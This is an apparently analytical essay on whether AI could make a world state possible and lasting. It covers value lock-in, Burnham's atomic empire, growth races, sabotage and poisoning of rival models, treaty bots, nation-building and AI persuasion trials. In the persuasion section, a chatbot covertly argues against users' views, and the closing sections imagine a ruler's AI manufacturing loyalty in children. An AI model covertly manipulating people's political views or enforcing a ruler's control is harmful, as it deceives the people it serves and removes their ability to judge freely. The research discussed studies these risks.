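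According to 80,000 Hours, the fullest study of whether AI could make such rule last is a report on lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. In their account, people preserve a founder's wishes badly because successors misunderstand the founder or want something else. Software could store a very detailed record of the founder's values and copy it exactly. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can, could run the institutions that carried those values out. If most of the world's economic and military power stood behind such an institution, they argue, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps much longer.

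Rough arithmetic shows why they find copying so important. Suppose each new human leader has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the founder's system, and each rules for 25 years. Over a thousand years and forty successions, the system would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of surviving. Now suppose each copy of a computer file has a 1 per cent chance of being damaged each year. If the state keeps eleven copies, compares them annually and corrects any that disagree with the majority, it loses the original only when at least six are damaged in the same year. If the faults are independent, this would happen about once in two billion years.

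In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider how fast lock-in could happen. They think AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If the twentieth century had happened at ten times its real speed, they note, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Among the challenges of such a period they include value lock-in, which a long-lasting world government could bring about. People might have to settle hard-to-reverse questions in weeks, and AI might then enforce their hurried decisions for centuries.

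### What could still go wrong for the rulers

An AI could inherit a state only if the people around the ruler allowed it. They would be accepting a master they could never overrule or outlive. Each might prefer an uncertain succession, or at least want to keep a secret way to switch the AI off. A human heir is no safer for the ruler, because an heir who is sure of the job gains from the ruler's early death. Without a clear heir, rivals who each control part of the state's machinery may fight over the rest.

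Perfect copying doesn't prevent drift either, because the same words can come to mean something new. Suppose the founder tells the AI to protect the founder's family. After ten generations with two children each, the latest generation has 1,024 members, and some will be plotting against others. The stored instruction is intact but no longer determines what the AI should do. The state could keep an early copy of the AI and ask it to decide such cases. But that copy would know nothing of the past 250 years until somebody briefed it, and that person could influence its answer.

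The calculation for the eleven copies also holds only if they fail independently. If an attacker changed all of them at once, or a bad update like CrowdStrike's reached them all, there would be no majority of sound copies to correct the faulty ones.

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) gives a reason to think AGI could make a complicated state less stable. Governments can live with conflicting aims because delay, vagueness and slow decisions spare them from having to resolve the conflicts. Suppose one law requires farmers to deliver their grain by Friday and another bans lorries from the road after dark. A human inspector would let a late lorry through, but a system that enforced both laws everywhere and at once could leave cities short of bread. A ruler could prevent this by telling the AI to use common sense, which good models now have plenty of. It is less clear what common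 sense would recommend when two provinces claim the same river.

Some shocks would come from outside politics. In 1859 a solar storm disrupted telegraphs across Europe and North America, and a storm of that size today could damage satellites and power grids over a wide area. A state whose policing depended on electricity might lose control of whole regions for weeks. Caplan points out that totalitarian governments are bad at foreseeing disasters, because reporting bad news looks like disloyalty, but that they are good at committing resources to the ones they take seriously. A world state that had chosen to stagnate would also have fewer new tools to respond with.

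New technology could be a shock to the regime. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the pace, a world ruler would have to cope with a century's worth of inventions in ten years, any of which might help rebels. The ruler could forbid the research, but would then have to stop improving the regime's own AI and trust that nobody else was secretly improving theirs.

History offers little guidance on how these dangers would balance out, because nobody has ever governed the whole world. Tim Worstall, commenting on Caplan's post at Econlib, suggested ancient Egypt as an example of how long a state can last without outside pressure. The same kind of kingship did keep returning there for three thousand years, but that period included some thirty dynasties, several long collapses and more than one foreign conquest, and no single regime lasted nearly that long. Caplan admits that there have been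 too few totalitarian regimes to prove much, and that the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counts as roughly one case.

Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could lead to lock-in, with societies staying stable for billions of years. In a later Cold Takes blog post, *Weak point in “most important century”*, he describes his own main treatment of the idea as "pretty hand-wavy".

Estimates of the chance of lasting totalitarian rule vary widely. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of such a regime arising over roughly the next century at below 1 per cent, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. That reason would not apply once a world state existed. Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He would raise this to 25 per cent if the number of countries fell to one.

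A thousand years is a very demanding standard. To have even odds of lasting that long, a regime's risk of falling would have to average less than 0.07 per cent a year. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, it would have even odds of lasting 69 years and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand.

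## How could one authority gain control of the whole world?

Automated police might keep a conquered world subdued, but they would not conquer it. Every other government would first have to give up its armed forces, and several of those governments would have nuclear weapons. When Morgenthau remarked that technology no longer prevented a world empire, he assumed that one nation would have a technical lead. The United States had such a lead for four years after 1945, and at least one American writer urged his government to use it.

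### Burnham's American empire

James Burnham, a former Marxist philosopher who had become a fierce anti-communist, argued in *The Struggle for the World* (1947) that the world would be safe only if a single power controlled all atomic weapons. He compared two centres of control to "a grenade with the pin already pulled". The leaders of each side would know that the other could destroy them at any moment, and that the other side's leaders feared the same. Neither side could rely on goodwill, so each would have a reason to strike first.

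Only the United States and the Soviet Union had the industry, the scientists and the population to hold a monopoly. Burnham thought a voluntary world government would be the best solution but could not come in time. So he proposed what he called a world empire, a state set up partly by force in which one nation has more than its share of power.

The United States would first offer Britain and its dominions a full political union, then press the non-communist countries of Europe into a federation. It would attract others with loans, trade and respect for their customs. Countries that held out would face economic sanctions and, as a last resort, bombs. The empire's one essential task would be to keep the atomic monopoly, and it could leave most other matters alone.

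This plan required less than the world community that the realists thought necessary. Burnham agreed that people must accept a government's authority, but thought they might do so only because its power seemed too great to challenge. But he did not think the United States could rule by terror, because it lacked the manpower and the political experience. He expected the world to destroy it if it tried. He had seen American soldiers demand to go home at the end of the war, and Congress give in to them. Automated enforcers would have supplied much of the missing manpower. They would also have weakened his assurance that an American empire would have to treat other nations as partners.

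Burnham expected the Soviet Union to have atomic weapons within about five years. It tested its first in August 1949, less than three years after his book was published. The bomb was a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb, whose design Soviet spies had obtained. The test ended the American monopoly on atomic weapons, which Burnham's plan had relied on as its final threat.

Even before the Soviet test, when the United States had the only atomic bombs and about half of the world's industrial output, it came nowhere near ruling the world. In 1947 it had only 13 bombs, which were too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union and no help in occupying it. Burnham himself complained that no people had ever taken up world power with less enthusiasm. AI might give a future leader plenty of weapons and an occupying force with no wish to go home. It would not make the leader's own people want an empire,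 although a small group that controlled the machines might not need their consent.

Burnham was wrong about what would happen if no single power had a monopoly on atomic weapons. He dismissed the idea that fear of retaliation would prevent an atomic war, but the United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other for forty years without fighting one. The threat of retaliation became the main reason neither could hope to conquer the other.

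### How a small lead could grow

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two ways AI could make a global government more likely. One country or coalition could become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers could agree to stronger global governance to manage very fast technological change.

To outgrow the rest of the world, a country would need its growth to keep speeding up. In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the richer one stays ahead by the same proportion. AI could change this if machines did nearly all the work, including physical work. A country could then use its output to build more machine workers, which would produce more output. Its growth rate would rise as its economy expanded.

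MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy model to show how faster-than-exponential growth can widen a lead. Suppose an economy's size at time *t* is *e* to the power *t*², and country A is one period ahead of country B on the same path. A's economy is then *e* to the power (2*t* + 1) times as large as B's, which is 2.7 times at the start, 20 times after one period and about 150 times after two. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay at 2.7.

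Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether a country could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, by outgrowing all the others. Trade makes this harder. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if it tried to pull ahead alone, other countries could trade with one another and grow faster as a bloc. The leader would therefore need more than half of world output to begin with. Forethought thinks AI could take the United States that far, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable shift would give the United States about 70 per cent.

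The United States and its allies together already have more than half of the world economy. Their coalition would look much like the one Burnham wanted, but it might not hold together. Suppose a hundred members each have an equal share of the world economy, and 51 of them combine to outgrow the other 49. Nothing then prevents 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to join in the first place. Forethought replies that a shared ideology might keep a coalition united, and that a single country could forbid its regions to break away.

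Cutting off trade would also hurt the leader, because no country can make advanced chips by itself. Forethought imagines output falling to a third of its former level. If the economy then doubled every year, it would recover in about nineteen months, and an ambitious government might accept that setback to dominate the world. Most economists, however, don't expect even very capable AI to speed up growth that much.

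Even a country whose economy outgrew all others would not automatically have a monopoly of force. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. This is partly because China protects North Korea, and partly because North Korea could do terrible damage to Seoul before it lost a war.

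### Disarming a nuclear power

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish between two levels of military superiority that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overwhelm its rivals by non-nuclear means, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks their power grids, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could prevent its rivals from retaliating at all. Only a strategic monopoly would let one state force the others to disarm.

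AI could help a state gain control of the world by finding its enemies' hidden weapons. Better sensors and analysis might reveal submarines and mobile missile launchers, which the state could then attack in a first strike. A missile defence system could shoot down missiles fired from those that survived.

An attacker would have very little room for error. Russia has about 1,700 long-range nuclear warheads ready for use. If a surprise attack destroyed 99 per cent of them, 17 would be left, and a defence that stopped nine out of ten of those would still let through one or two, each able to destroy the centre of a large city. The attacker could not rehearse the operation and would have to trust an AI's estimate that it would work. Seven countries besides Russia and the United States have nuclear weapons, and after seeing Russia disarmed they would have strong reason to put their own forces on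 alert.

Merely approaching this capability could start a war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a state with a truly effective missile defence could strike first without fearing retaliation. A leading power that expected a rival to acquire one might therefore attack while it still had the advantage. Burnham made the same argument about two atomic powers, but it is more convincing here because the fear of retaliation that kept the peace during the Cold War would be disappearing.

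### Sabotage

Rivals could also act long before one country's lead became decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to respond with sabotage if a state tries to dominate the world through AI, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A rival might secretly interfere with the training of a new model or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds intermediate steps, such as "poisoning" a model by corrupting the data it learns from. The threat alone might make governments hold back. The paper compares this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences so that neither could undermine the other's deterrent.

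A saboteur could easily locate the largest data centres, which are so big that researchers can estimate their computing power by counting the rooftop cooling units in commercial satellite pictures. Knowing when to act is much harder, because no event as obvious as an atomic test separates an ordinary new model from one that threatens the balance of power. Hendrycks and colleagues list choosing a threshold among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

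Hendrycks and colleagues write that the AI superpowers already deter each other in this way. The history of nuclear sabotage gives some reason for doubt. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. An open attack on an American or Chinese data centre would be far riskier than any of these. Covert sabotage is more likely, but Stuxnet only delayed the Iranians. A delay might still prevent a country from dominating the world if its rivals used the time to catch up.

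### Copying the leader

Forethought considers imitation the strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. The leading country has to discover each technology, while its rivals can copy it. They can steal the plans, take apart a robot they have bought, or train their own AI on a better model's answers (known as distillation). Sometimes they only need to learn that a method works.

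Ordinary business would also spread the technology. An American company with a brilliant AI engineer would earn more by renting it to German factories than by keeping it at home. The factories would then build the new robots in Germany. The American government could forbid such rentals, but American companies would lose money and lobby against the ban.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum, replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that leaks would mostly stop once AI did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. That may be right about spies, but the argument depends on the AIs never leaking anything themselves and on nobody copying the files that contain them. The commenter accepts that other countries could still attack the leading country or cut off its trade.

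### Who was ahead in late 2026

The United States is far ahead of China in the computing power that AI runs on. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. They used the site's cooling equipment and Huawei's chip sales to estimate that it has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even the top of the range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

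Comparing two sites can mislead because China has other data centres, but comparing the chipmakers gives a similar result. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. A shortage of fast memory is one of the things holding it back. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. In *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, Yew and Wen (2026) see China's plentiful electricity as a way to narrow the gap, but electricity can't make up for missing chips indefinitely.

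Chinese companies have partly got around the shortage by renting computers abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, gives figures that put this rented capacity at about twelve times that of Horinger:

| Computing power | In H100 chips |
|---|---|
| Horinger, late 2026 (Cottier and Bye) | 81,000 |
| Horinger, early 2028 (Epoch AI projection) | 141,000 |
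| Colossus 2, late 2026 (from Cottier and Bye's comparison) | about 1.1 million |
| Foreign capacity rented by China, 2026 (ServerNews) | about 1 million |
| Foreign capacity rented by China, end of 2027 (ServerNews forecast) | 2.8 million |

Rented computers are a weak basis for resisting a would-be world ruler, who could have them switched off. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in November the American government and AI companies moved to block smuggled chips, foreign rentals and distillation together. If they succeed, the forecast for 2027 will be far too high.

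The models themselves are much closer together. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between the best closed models, which companies sell access to but don't release, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading open-weight model on 3 December, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that an American model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead measured the length of the tasks that models can complete, and found a lag of about 4.4 months.

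The United States has close to a monopoly on computing power, but it is far from having one on knowledge. Computing power matters a great deal for world control because it limits how many AI workers, analysts and drone pilots a country can run at once. Two countries with equally good models would be very unequal if one could run twenty-five times as many copies. But a rival with a good model and fewer copies could still design weapons, find holes in the leading country's software and keep its nuclear forces hidden. The American advantage also depends on chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands.

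A three-month lead might also be longer than it sounds. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible, 93 days would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. Raschka notes that companies may have had private models at these levels earlier, which would make the real lead longer. But the American atomic monopoly lasted four years without producing a world state.

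### Would rivals agree to machines that police them?

The major powers could instead set up a common authority by agreement. This has long been difficult because each expects the others to cheat. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States would have given up its atomic bombs only after an international inspection system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and refused to give up its own veto over the punishment of violators.

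AI might make treaties harder to break. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that two nations could restrict their automated armies so that the armies couldn't violate a treaty, or have a "treaty bot" enforce it on both. A general can order soldiers to cross a border in violation of a treaty, but if software prevents drones from crossing, and the other side can confirm this, the two governments have less need to trust each other's intentions.

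They would still have to trust the inspection. Each side would need to know that the other's drones run the agreed software, that nobody can change it later, and that there is no hidden second fleet. Inspectors who could establish all this would also learn how to defeat the army they were inspecting. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose AI negotiators that handle both sides' secrets, announce only the final deal and then forget everything else. An AI inspector might work the same way and report only whether the drones comply. But a government that fears secret loyalties in its own AI will fear them even more in an inspector that its rival helped to train.

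Burnham noticed a harder problem, enforcement, in 1946, when the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy. He argued that if the commission really made the decisions about atomic weapons, it would outrank the Security Council: "Who controls the atom will control the world." A treaty bot able to compel the United States and China would likewise be stronger than either of them, and both would want to control it. If it were weaker, a country that felt strong enough could ignore it. The two governments could agree to a narrower system in which each relied on its own forces to punish the other's violations, but that would be a treaty between independent states, not a world state.

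Agreement is even harder once one country is ahead. The leading country may prefer to wait and win, and the country behind may suspect that a treaty would make its inferiority permanent. Agreement would be easier if neither knew who was going to win, or if both feared the technology more than they feared each other.

An AI that no government could control might become the outside enemy that a world government would otherwise lack. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that such an AI would endanger every state, whoever had built it. But fear of an outsider is often not enough to unite states. Burnham observed that the Greek city-states failed to unite even against Macedonia and then Rome. Governments in 2026 also seem to fear one another's AI more than AI in general. Fagley made the same point about the atomic bomb in 1946.

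### What governments signed in the autumn of 2026

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

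Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, went further and called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Burnham's objection to United Nations bodies applies here too. An overseer can report that a country has broken the rules, but it has no forces of its own, and the permanent members of the Security Council can veto any attempt to use their forces.

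The American position made even this unlikely. On 19 November President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). His government has accepted some outside checks at home. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six American companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. But letting companies choose and pay their own auditors is a much smaller concession than admitting foreign inspectors, let alone giving a foreign machine the power to shut down a data centre.

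None of these documents would move any armed force from a national government to a common authority. But they are poor evidence of what governments would accept after a disaster. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain did not agree to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground until August 1963, seventeen years after the Baruch Plan and ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the treaty let all three keep their weapons.

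## Could enforcement create the community that is missing?

Even a ruler who conquered every country would begin without a world community. The realists thought such a state would fail, because they believed a community had to exist before a state could. But many nations formed under governments that took control first and won loyalty later. If a world state could do the same, force would only have to hold it together until its subjects, or their grandchildren, came to feel that they belonged to it.

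### Speer's criticism of Morgenthau

Speer accused Morgenthau of taking his diagnosis from Thomas Hobbes and his cure from John Locke. Morgenthau described states much as Hobbes had described people without a government, as rivals who seek power and can't trust one another. Hobbes concluded that only a ruler strong enough to compel everybody could end the fighting. Morgenthau's remedy was closer to Locke's, in which people who already have some moral ties set up a government to protect what they have. *Echoes of a Forgotten Past* quotes Speer calling the predicament "super-Hobbesian" and the solution "gradualist".

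If states were as hungry for power as Morgenthau said, diplomats would be unlikely to talk them into a community, and a world government might have to come first. Speer used this argument to defend federal government, but a conqueror could use it too.

Speer traced Morgenthau's position to German Romantic nationalism, which treated a nation as something like a living thing that must grow before it can have a government. Morgenthau never cited the writers Speer had in mind, so Speer was guessing from what a German student of that generation would have read. Even if Speer guessed correctly, he explained only where the idea came from, not whether it is true.

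His best evidence was the American Civil War, which he thought showed the power of government coercion "to unify where the organic factors divide". The defeated side eventually became loyal. In 1898 Joseph Wheeler, a former Confederate general, led American troops against Spain in Cuba.

Force kept the South in the Union, but the federal government won white Southerners' loyalty partly by no longer coercing them. In 1877 it stopped using troops to protect Black Southerners' rights, and white Southerners went on to take the vote away from most Black people there.

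### How France made its peasants French

France is the standard example of a state that made a nation. In 1794 the revolutionary politician Henri Grégoire estimated that only three million of its 29 million people could speak French. The rest spoke Breton, Basque, Occitan and dozens of other languages and dialects. In *Peasants into Frenchmen*, Weber (1976) argued that France achieved national unity much later than people usually suppose, and that for a century after the Revolution millions of peasants still lived much as their ancestors had. Between 1870 and 1914, roads, markets, schools and military service drew them into the nation. Conscription took young men out of their villages and made them live alongside recruits from the rest of the country.

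The French government saw schools as a way to keep order and spread the French language. François Guizot, the minister behind the school law of 1833, wanted elementary education to be "a guarantee of order and social stability", according to a passage by Weber quoted in Econlib (2013). Paul Lorain, an adviser to Guizot, wrote in 1837 that "each school shall be a colony of French language in a conquered land".

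In *French*, Blanc and Kubo (2023) tested whether the schools worked. Guizot's law required places with more than 500 inhabitants to build a boys' school, with approved textbooks and lessons in French and national history. Places just above and just below 500 were otherwise much alike, so the economists compared them to estimate the law's effect. Using a survey of everyday speech in 577 municipalities around 1900, they found that the law had brought local speech at least 20 per cent closer to standard French. The law seems to have changed loyalties too. During the Second World War, more than a century later, the places above the threshold produced more Resistance heroes and fewer Nazi collaborators.

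The schools succeeded partly because people wanted them. Blanc and Kubo find that local elites and a growing demand for education drove the change, and cite other research in which forced assimilation provoked a backlash among minorities. A world state might get a similar welcome if its schools led to good jobs, but that would be harder to arrange if machines did most of the work.

People can become loyal to a state before they all share a language. *Peasants into Frenchmen* (Baycroft 1995), an article that borrows Weber's title, examines Flemish-speaking peasants in northern France. French spread among them mainly before 1860 and after 1945, but they became loyal to France between those dates, while Flemish was still strong in their churches, businesses and even primary schools. Baycroft attributes their loyalty to a solidly established central administration. This is encouraging for a world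 state, which could build loyalty without replacing languages such as Flemish, Yoruba and Japanese.

A world state with automated enforcers would lack some of France's other advantages. It would not need to conscript young people, so it would lack an institution that mixed them together. It would also have no foreign enemy like Germany, which defeated France in 1871 and took Alsace and part of Lorraine.

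### Why the Soviet Union failed to do the same

The Soviet Union had schools, conscription and far more coercion. It annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940 and retook them from Germany in 1944. In March 1949 it deported about 90,000 of their people to remote parts of the country. In 1989, well over a million people joined hands in a chain across the three republics to demand independence, which they won by the end of 1991.

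*Mark R. Beissinger* (2020), Democracy Paradox's review of a book on the Soviet collapse, points out that France lost no territory when its old monarchy fell, while the Soviet Union split into fifteen states. Language can't explain the difference, since most French people did not speak French in 1789.

A better explanation is that the French state reached its peasants before any rival nation had taught them to read. Darden and Grzymala-Busse (2006), in *The Great Divide*, argue that the ideas about the nation taught in a community's first round of mass schooling last unusually long, because the first generation to go to school passes them on at home. Where most people had learned to read before communism arrived, they tended to see it as a foreign imposition. Darden and Grzymala-Busse use this to explain why communist parties lost the first free elections and left power in 55 per cent of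 former Soviet bloc countries, but held on or returned in the rest.

The Soviet referendum of March 1991 fits this pattern. In Central Asia, where the Soviet Union had brought mass literacy, officials reported that more than 90 per cent of voters wanted to keep the union. The Baltic republics, Armenia, Georgia and Moldova refused to organize the vote.

*Appropriation and subversion*, a study of Russia's regions, disputes the idea that earlier education made people more likely to resist later. It argues that the Communist Party recruited heavily among the educated and absorbed them. This is a good reason to doubt that literacy alone makes people resist, but the study is weaker evidence about conquered nations, because Russians had less reason than Estonians to see the party as foreign.

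The Soviet government also gave the larger nationalities their own republics, with schools in their own languages, and recorded each person's nationality in their passport, all things the French government had refused to do. When central control weakened, people who wanted to leave already had a parliament and a border. So the case doesn't show that coercion can never make one nation out of many, because the Soviet government only partly tried to make one.

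A world state founded now would resemble the Soviet Union ruling Estonia much more often than France ruling Brittany. About seven in eight adults worldwide can already read, and most of them went to schools that taught them which nation they belonged to. The ruler would have to undo that teaching and prevent parents from repeating it at home.

### Wendt's argument from recognition

Wendt (2003) is more optimistic than the realists about achieving a world state. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, he guesses that one will arrive within 100 to 200 years, but he also argues that a world state held together by force would not last.

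His argument starts from the idea that people want recognition as well as physical safety. Recognition means that others treat them as people who count and have rights. Slaves lack it, and so do enemies in a lawless world. Nations also want recognition, because their members can't be secure if outsiders think the nation doesn't count. People who lack recognition will struggle for it, and sometimes die in the struggle.

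As weapons become more destructive, war becomes too damaging a way to pursue this struggle. Wendt expects states to accept one another's sovereignty, then to give up war, then to defend one another against attack. Even then, each state could change its mind. He thinks recognition is secure only when somebody can enforce it, so in the last step states hand control of organized force to a common authority.

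Wendt distinguishes two standards for a state. A "Weberian" state, after the sociologist Max Weber, has a monopoly on force that its subjects regard as legitimate. A "Hegelian" state, after the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, also recognizes all its members as equals. A world state that met only the Weberian standard would be an empire, and Wendt expects the peoples it treated as inferior to break away eventually. If Germany and its allies had conquered the world in the 1940s, he argues, either their subjects would have revolted or the conquerors would have come to recognize them as equals, which would have produced a stable world state.

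Wendt allows a world state to come before a world community, provided the conqueror eventually treats the conquered as equals. A ruler who relied permanently on force would deny them the equal treatment that could make the state last.

Wendt gives two reasons why unequal rule is unstable. People who lack recognition obey half-heartedly, so the ruler has to keep coercing them. The ruler also gets little satisfaction from their respect, because he considers them worthless. As evidence, Wendt can cite the colonial empires, where most of the world's people lived in 1945 without being treated as full subjects. Most of those empires were gone within a few decades.

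AI weakens the first reason by making coercion easier. The second matters only if the ruler wants the respect of the masses, and a ruler might be content with the admiration of a few thousand supporters. Wendt also concedes that unequal states have survived for long periods because people fear death, believe they deserve no better or can't organize. Surveillance would make it even harder for them to organize.

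Wendt also sets no date for his "long run", so an empire that lasted three centuries would not refute him. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that little except death is beyond human choice. That objection applies to the fall of an empire as much as to the rise of a world state. Wendt gives good reason to expect that conquered peoples would keep wanting equality, but much less reason to think they would get it from a ruler with automated enforcers.

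### Changing opinions by chatbot

A ruler might try to change what people want. Morgenthau counted control over minds among the requirements of a stable world empire, but the press and radio of his day sent everyone the same message and did not allow a two-way conversation. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI is more effective at changing minds, in experiments with tens of thousands of people.

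In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. One version of GPT-4o moved the average rating by nearly 12 points, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point.

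AI also persuades better than skilled people, at least in writing. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions. When the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

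Rulers may care more about what people do than what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, covering 14,779 people, in which a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by an average of 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This suggests that AI could more easily help a ruler get loyal subjects to act than win over disloyal ones.

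All three studies paid people to sit through a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use as an everyday assistant. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36. In a referendum on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the two methods would have shifted the vote by about 1 point and 21 points respectively.

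Lack of exposure explains only a small part of the difference. In the first group, 40 per cent never encountered the hidden argument, but Velez and colleagues estimate that even those who did moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those who gave it few, but were no more persuaded. One likely reason is that a brief remark in a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. The group as a whole also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

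### From a conversation to a lifetime

A world ruler would have powers that no experimenter has. The hidden campaign had to rely on occasional brief remarks, but a government could require every pupil and employee to have a long political conversation with its AI each day. It could also silence opposing views. The effects in the trials probably faded partly because people went back to friends and newspapers that disagreed with the AI. Past monopolies of information were incomplete (people in northern Estonia could watch Finnish television), but a world state would have no foreign broadcasters.

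A ruler who controlled the press would also have some influence over AI models built by others, because models learn from published text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), based on a collection of 118 million articles from state media, found that such articles make up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web text available in Uyghur. Under a world monopoly on the press, the share could approach 100 per cent in every language.

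However, the trials measured something much weaker than loyalty. Participants gave up nothing by moving a slider and little by signing a petition. A loyal subject of a world state would have to report a cousin's plot, or accept a ruling that gave a river to the country next door. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive subjects. A national identity learned from one's parents would probably be among the hardest things to change.

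Even when a ruler has a monopoly on information, people can stop believing what they are told. Soviet citizens joked that there was no truth in *Izvestia* ("News") and no news in *Pravda* ("Truth"). People might likewise distrust an AI that everyone knew to be the ruler's, however good its arguments were.

The trials also tested adults, whereas the evidence from France and the Soviet Union is largely about children. Nobody has compared children taught for ten years by a government's AI with children taught by ordinary teachers. North Korea probably comes closest to a lifelong monopoly of information, but its people have such strong reasons to hide their opinions that outsiders can't tell how much of their loyalty is real. If AI can produce lasting loyalty at all, it will probably do so among people born under the world state. The ruler would then have to rely on force for at least a generation,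 and for longer if families passed on older loyalties.

### Would manufactured assent make a community?

Suppose the effort succeeded. A century after the conquest, most people in Lagos and Lyon sincerely support the world government and believe its courts are fair, because its AI has taught them to since they were four.

One can argue that a world community would then exist, because a community consists of shared loyalties and ideas of justice, however people acquired them. Governments deliberately taught much of today's national feeling, and few people would say that the French aren't a nation just because Guizot's schools helped make them one. A state also meets Wendt's Weberian standard as long as its subjects regard it as right, and he accepts that monarchies, communist states and even dictatorships have sometimes met it.

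The French case also shows that loyalty taught by a state can become independent of that state. In 1940 the Third Republic collapsed, and the government that replaced it told people to cooperate with Germany. The Resistance fighters from Guizot's school towns disobeyed the authorities out of loyalty to France.

One can object that this would still be indirect obedience, because the rulers would have produced the opinion that is supposed to support them. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that people's acceptance of a power can't justify it if the power produced that acceptance by coercion. Wendt similarly argues that recognition is worth having only when people give it freely. In his view, people whom a regime has taught to expect no recognition still have an interest in it, and may fight for it once they notice that interest.

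A community also has to connect its members with one another. A ruler's AI could persuade people in Lagos and people in Lyon that the government protects them from each other. Both groups would be sincerely loyal to the ruler, but they would share no idea of justice and might go to war if the ruler disappeared. French schools, by contrast, taught children in Brittany and Provence that they belonged to the same nation.

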